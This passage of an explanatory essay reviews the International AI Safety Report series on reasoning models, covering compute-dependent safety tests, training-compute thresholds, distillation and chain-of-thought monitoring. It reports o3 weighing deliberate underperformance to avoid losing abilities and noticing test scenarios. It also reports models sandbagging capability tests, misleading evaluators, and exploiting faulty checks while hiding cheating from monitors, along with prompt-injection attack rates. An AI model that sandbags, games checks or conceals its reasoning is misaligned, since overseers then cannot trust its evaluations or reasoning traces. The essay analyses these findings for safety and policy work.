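| January 2025 | Inference scaling is a "potentially more effective additional scaling approach" | Slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress are all possible; in the chair's note, the pace "may remain high or even accelerate" |
| October 2025 | Gains come from reasoning training and inference-time enhancements "rather than simply training larger models" | In the article published the same day, continued improvement is more likely than a plateau |
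| February 2026 | Gains come increasingly from post-training and extra compute at the time of use, "rather than from increasing model size alone" | Progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate |

Because of the words "simply" and "alone", the two later reports don't rule out a contribution from larger models as well. This caution was wise, given evidence of renewed progress in pre-training later in 2026.

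The 2026 edition forecasts a wider range of outcomes than the first edition. The slowest outcome in January 2025 was slow progress, while the 2026 edition also allows for no progress at all. One reason may be that it looks as far ahead as 2030, and more can go wrong in five years than in the "coming months and years" of the first edition. The October article is the most optimistic of the three publications, but it is an opinion piece by Bengio and two colleagues. A report that has to incorporate comments from a large panel of experts will tend to include more possibilities.

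A wide range reflects the uncertainty, but it gives a government little help in choosing between policies. The 2026 edition recommends watching for real-world task results, the rate of new algorithms and new kinds of ability. By the end of the year, the evidence from software and mathematics, at least, pointed towards the faster scenarios.

### After February 2026

The series seems to have published no edition or Key Update since February 2026, whereas two Key Updates followed the first edition within ten months in 2025. *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated on 1 June 2026, describes the February edition as the second major instalment. The series' latest FrontierMath score for the best AI systems is therefore still about 25%.

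Bengio is also doing similar work at the United Nations, where he and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose scientists come from all five UN regions. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers seven areas, including the science of AI and its likely development. The panel's overview doesn't mention reasoning models or inference scaling, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

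The panel also repeats the point that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Bengio sounded more certain about the direction of progress than the 2026 edition does. In a statement in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said that AI capabilities "are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". He was describing the present, so a later plateau is still possible, but his statement leaves little room for the view that progress had already stalled by mid-2026. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

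## What do the reports say reasoning models mean for safety tests, oversight and rules?

In the chair's note on o3, Bengio wrote that the trends behind the model's results "could have profound implications for AI risks". He named cyber and biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use. Earlier advances in science and programming had led to more evidence of cyber and biological attack risks, so he reasoned that another advance might do the same. He had no evidence that o3 had done any harm, and he noted that its abilities could also help protect against misuse and malfunctions. He called evidence on safety and security an urgent priority for "the coming weeks and months".

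It took longer than that. The table shows what Bengio and colleagues could report on each risk by February 2026, in the October 2025 update and the second edition.

| Risk in the chair's note | Evidence by February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Biological attacks | o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, but studies of whether AI helps people with the practical work gave mixed results |
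| Cyberattacks | An AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in a software security competition, and criminal and state-linked groups were using AI |
| Jobs | Studies in the US and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, but several others found declines for early-career workers in the most exposed occupations |
| Loss of control | In laboratory experiments, models sometimes recognised that they were in a test and misled evaluators, but they lacked the abilities to escape human control |
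| Energy use | Projections put the electricity for AI computing in 2026 at about the consumption of Austria or Finland |

Little of this evidence is about reasoning itself. The virology result comes closest, but a score for o3 alone doesn't show how much is due to its reasoning and how much to what it learned in pre-training.

Energy use is the risk most directly linked to inference scaling, because a model that writes a hundred times as much needs roughly a hundred times the computing for each answer. But Bengio and colleagues give it less attention as a harm in the second edition than in the first. They narrowed the scope to exclude environmental impacts, so they discuss electricity mainly as a possible limit on AI's growth.

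### Extra safeguards for three companies' models

The clearest change in practice was extra protection against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released advanced models with this protection. All three companies' models could reason at length before answering, but the companies gave different reasons for adding it.

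Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3", which requires stronger security against theft of the model and restrictions designed to stop people using it to develop weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the thresholds that make this level compulsory, but it couldn't rule out that further testing would show it had.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, as "High capability". Its safety framework uses this level for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either could help a novice create a biological weapon, but could not rule it out.

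Google DeepMind determined that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in this area to count as an early warning sign. This positive test result is limited, since an early warning is supposed to come before a model reaches the critical level.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, omits this distinction and says that all three companies' tests "could not rule out" misuse. Its readers would miss the one case in which a company reported a warning sign. The 2026 edition describes the companies separately again, but its list of key developments mentions only companies that couldn't rule out the danger. It would be a worse mistake to conclude that the tests showed the models enable novices to build weapons, because none of the three companies reported finding that.

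A company may also report that it "could not rule out" a danger because its test was weak, even if its model is harmless. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 edition why strong tests are rare in this field. The most informative kind is an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. But a realistic study of weapons development could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Early uplift studies found little or no benefit from AI, but a later one found that a model without safeguards helped people substantially on substitute tasks. Success on a substitute task does not show that someone could obtain the materials and equipment for a real weapon.

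Anthropic's and OpenAI's extra safeguards therefore reflect the limits of their tests as well as the abilities of their models. Precautions seem sensible under that uncertainty, given how bad the worst outcome would be. But a government can't measure how dangerous AI has become by counting the models with such safeguards.

### A safety test covers only the computing power it used

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the "effective capabilities" of reasoning models can change after development, because the models perform better when they get more computing power for each answer. This also makes test results harder to interpret, since a safety test result holds only for the compute budgets tested. A model that fails at a dangerous task within 10,000 tokens may succeed within a million.

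They illustrate this with s1, the small research model trained on 1,000 examples. On AIME 2024, a variant of s1 rose from 3.3% to 40.0% when it used about six times as many thinking tokens. AIME isn't a safety test, but a test at the lower limit alone would have badly underrated the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has also found that higher token limits change the measured ability of AI agents, which matters more for safety than exam scores do.

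A simple calculation shows what a company would need to know. Suppose it considers a model dangerous if the model scores *D* percent on some test, and the model scores *S* percent at the budget the company used. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds *b* points, the model reaches the danger level when its budget grows by a factor of

$$10^{(D-S)/b}.$$

For a model that falls 15 points short, the factor is about 32 if *b* is 10 and only about 3 if *b* is 30. The company can't tell which case applies by testing at a single budget. The formula exaggerates the danger where the curve flattens, but the company also needs to test at several budgets to find out where that happens.

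The success rate of an attack also depends on the number of attempts. In the November update, Bengio and colleagues report on prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model input designed to get around its safeguards. Attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time against recent models. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 7% for one attempt and 99.9% for a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, so the last figure is probably too high. Still, the same safeguard could have a reported attack success rate of 7% or 50%, so readers need to know how many attempts were allowed to interpret either number.

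A company can reduce the problem by testing at several compute budgets and leaving a margin for later improvement. According to the 2026 edition, companies' safety frameworks vary in how often they require tests and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can also cap the compute users can apply to each answer. The developer of an open-weight model can't set such a cap, because anyone can download the weights. It also can't recall the model, so its safety test would have to cover compute budgets that people might use years later, with better software around the model.

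### Rules based on training compute

Some rules are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which seems to avoid these difficulties. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication), and a US executive order, since revoked, set one of 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, and a regulator doesn't need to agree with the developer about which abilities are dangerous. The great majority of AI models use far less computation, so they aren't covered.

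In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord argues that inference scaling threatens to break this approach. He starts from the exchange rate between training and inference compute and suggests a rule of thumb. If *T* is the number of operations in pre-training and *k* is the factor by which a user increases inference compute, the model performs about as well as one with a pre-training compute of

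$$T_{\text{eff}}=T\times k^{0.7}.$$

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is well below the EU threshold. It would need about 27 times the usual inference compute to match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, and about 720 times to match one trained with 10²⁶. Ord's own example is a 10,000-fold increase, which would make the same model match one trained with nearly 10²⁷.

Increasing compute this much would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it is affordable for a few important questions. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 720 times the compute costs $7.20. Ord expects people to use very large increases on a small number of tasks first. Those are also the cases a regulator would worry about most, because a person who wants help with one attack doesn't need many answers.

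The main limitation, which Ord acknowledges, is that many techniques stop helping beyond some point, so a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the compute. In early 2025 he thought developers were pushing these limits back quickly, citing o3's use of about 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the smallest reasoning model in ARC Prize's chart. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that o1-mini itself could have used the extra compute. Ord's formula is best read as a warning about how far a threshold might fail, and can't be used to predict what a particular small model will do with a large amount of compute.

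A model has to learn to use a long chain of thought, and regulators can count the compute used in that training. This can alert them to models from companies that use enormous amounts of reinforcement learning, but not to s1, whose reasoning training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Even if each chip had performed 10¹⁵ operations a second throughout, the total would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one 400,000th of the EU threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also points out that the additional training can take extremely little compute and still bring large gains.

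Ord considers two ways to fix the threshold. A regulator could count inference compute toward it, but then the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. The law would have to govern uses of a model as well as the model itself, which is harder to enforce. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the high threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long answers. The rule would then still apply to models rather than their uses, but someone would have to decide which kinds of training count, and almost every new general-purpose model might qualify now that reasoning training is standard.

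*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on how governments might regulate inference, summarises three similar conclusions from other researchers. Hooker calls compute thresholds shortsighted because they leave out improvements made at the time of use and depend on a stable relationship between training compute and ability. Pistillo and Villalobos list heavy use of inference compute as one of four ways a developer could stay under a threshold. Watson wants rules that account for several causes of capability. None of them defends training compute as a sufficient measure, but the overall position is milder than Ord's talk of "breaking" the strategy. According to *Beyond Training*, thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but they can't be the whole of a regulatory system.

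That seems right, because a first filter can miss some cases and still be useful, as long as nobody treats a model below the threshold as proven safe. Regulators can also learn something about a model's starting point from its training compute, and OpenAI's results in 2026 suggest that better pre-training still matters.

Bengio and colleagues discuss this only briefly. In the 2026 edition they write, citing Ord and Hooker, that inference scaling "may challenge the effectiveness" of training-compute thresholds. They give this as an example of technology changing faster than laws and, in keeping with their mandate, don't say what should replace the thresholds. Elsewhere they say that risk thresholds for general-purpose AI depend on a combination of factors, including capabilities, impact, reach and compute.

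Inference scaling adds to a problem regulators already had. Any fixed training-compute threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. If that compute falls threefold a year, which is within Bengio and colleagues' range, then in about two years a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to match a model trained today with 10²⁵.

Regulators could instead set rules based on what models can do, as the companies' own safety frameworks largely try to. But a model's test results depend on how much computing power and how many attempts it is given, so the rules would need to set a minimum for both. Otherwise a developer could keep its model below a capability threshold by limiting them during testing.

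### How distillation spreads reasoning ability

Ord expects inference scaling to reduce some risks. If a new model needs 100 times the usual compute per answer, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips, so its immediate effect is smaller. Stealing the weights also becomes less attractive, because the thief still has to pay for every long answer. For the same reason, open-weight models would be less useful to their users and less dangerous if misused.

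Distillation, the method behind s1, weakens this argument because it can move part of the ability from answers that take a lot of computing into the weights of a model that needs less. The "student" model learns from the "teacher" model's text which habits lead to right answers, so it doesn't need millions of attempts to discover them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes this as decoupling a model's capabilities from the original training run. A record of how much computing went into the student is then of little use for working out where its ability came from.

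Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that distillation can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities "even from closed-source models", because training a student model requires only the teacher model's outputs. Safeguards don't necessarily spread with the capabilities. The filters around a company's model are separate software, so distillation doesn't copy them. Whether the student model refuses dangerous requests depends on what its own developer includes in its training.

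Their main example is DeepSeek. They describe R1 as a large teacher whose reasoning outputs DeepSeek used to fine-tune "smaller student models, including DeepSeek-V3", reportedly for about $10,000. Calling V3 smaller looks wrong. R1 and V3 share a base model, which is why the Apple researchers could use them to compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one. Fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but normally not their number, so V3 should be as large as R1. That makes V3 a poor example of transferring a large model's ability to a smaller one.

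According to Bengio and colleagues, the $10,000 covers only fine-tuning. It excludes the cost of pre-training V3, the model that was fine-tuned, and of making the teacher. Building a model like V3 from scratch would therefore cost more than $10,000, but someone who can download a good base model and obtain a teacher's outputs might get a useful reasoning model for very little money. s1 is better evidence for this because its developers published their method and results.

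Bengio and colleagues add that distillation can't directly advance the state of the art, because it requires an existing teacher model. This is true if the teacher and the student use similar amounts of computing power on each answer. Ord describes a way around this limit, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but uses far more computing power on each answer.

His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It started with a model that suggested moves for a given position and estimated the chance of winning. A search program then called this model thousands of times per move to explore possible continuations of the game, so the combination played better than the model alone, but much more slowly. After 25,000 games between two copies of this combination, DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves that the search had chosen. The improved model made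 better moves without searching, and combining it with search made the program stronger still. DeepMind repeated the cycle many times.

Ord thinks a similar cycle might produce very rapid progress in language models. A developer would let a model reason at great length, train a new version to reach the same answers more quickly, and then let that version reason at length. This method suits Go unusually well because every game ends with a clear winner, and it suits mathematics and programming almost as well. In most other work, a model could just as easily learn to repeat its own mistakes, which is the "model collapse" that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

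Much of the computing in such a cycle would go into producing answers inside the company. It would count towards a training-compute threshold only if the regulator includes computing used to generate training data.

### Reading the chain of thought

Reasoning models also have an advantage for oversight because they write out intermediate steps that people or other programs can read. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues write that these steps "could potentially reveal concerning behaviours", but they say it is an open question how reliable monitoring these steps is.

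The 2026 edition gives two examples of what such monitoring can find. In one test, researchers gave o3 questions about dangerous capabilities and told it that it might lose some of its abilities if it scored high. Its chain of thought included the question of whether to do badly on purpose in order to be deployed. In another test, researchers gave o3 unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. Its chain of thought included the possibility that this was "a test scenario".

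A final answer alone would have revealed neither. This matters for every safety test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Evaluators know to distrust a result if the chain of thought mentions the test, but they learn much less if it doesn't, because a model might respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

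The excerpts show possibilities that o3 wrote about, but they don't establish what it would have done outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues stress in both reports that such evidence comes mostly from artificial settings. They also judged in February 2026 that models did not yet have the combination of abilities needed for a serious loss of control.

A chain of thought can be misleading because it is an output of the model. When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, nothing requires the written steps to be a complete or accurate record of how the model reached it. A model could choose an answer because of some feature of the question, then write a plausible derivation that never mentions that feature. The October update cites several studies that found the written steps don't always represent the model's reasoning.

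How much this matters probably depends on the task. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing things down, the written steps must contain at least some of the reasoning behind the answer. On an easy question, the model may not need the steps, and they could have little to do with how it reached the answer. Monitoring would then be most useful for long, complicated plans, which are also the ones that worry people most. This is encouraging but not guaranteed, and monitoring could become less useful if models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

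Developers can also damage the method by using it in training. Suppose a model can earn a reward of 1 either by solving a task properly, which works in 30% of attempts, or by exploiting a fault in the automatic check, which always works. A monitor reads the chain of thought, and the developer subtracts a penalty *c* whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. The average rewards are as follows.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
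|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Cheating, with the plan written down | 1 − *c* |
| Cheating, with no sign of it in the chain of thought | 1 |

A larger penalty for writing plans to cheat in the chain of thought makes such plans rarer, but cheating that leaves no trace still earns the highest reward, so training may remove the evidence without stopping the behaviour. In the November update, Bengio and colleagues warn that feedback based on the chain of thought may lead a model to conceal suspicious steps while it continues to produce undesired outputs. The 2026 edition repeats the warning about models that developers train to produce harmless-looking chains of thought.

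A developer can avoid this trap by using the monitor only to detect problems and keeping its results out of the reward. In the example, the right response to a written plan to cheat is to repair the automatic check so that cheating is no longer rewarded. This takes more work than adding a penalty, so a company in a hurry may be tempted to add the penalty instead, especially since it makes the monitor's reports look better.

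In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought chain-of-thought monitoring might provide "some monitoring opportunities". In February 2026, they called it an effective way to understand and spot flaws in how models reason, but also listed more ways it can fail. They treat it as one layer of protection among several, alongside filters on a model's inputs and outputs, limits on what an AI agent can do, and human approval of important actions. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. A chain-of-thought monitor and an output filter check different text, but Bengio and colleagues note that attacks designed to defeat each layer in turn can get through several of them.

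Researchers are also trying to check models by examining their internal calculations instead of relying on what they write. Anthropic began doing this in 2025 to study whether its models recognise when they are being tested. According to the 2026 edition, such methods are still uncommon, and nobody has shown that they can compete with other ways of evaluating a model. For now, the chain of thought is much easier to read than anything else inside a reasoning model, so developers have a strong reason to avoid training that makes it less informative.
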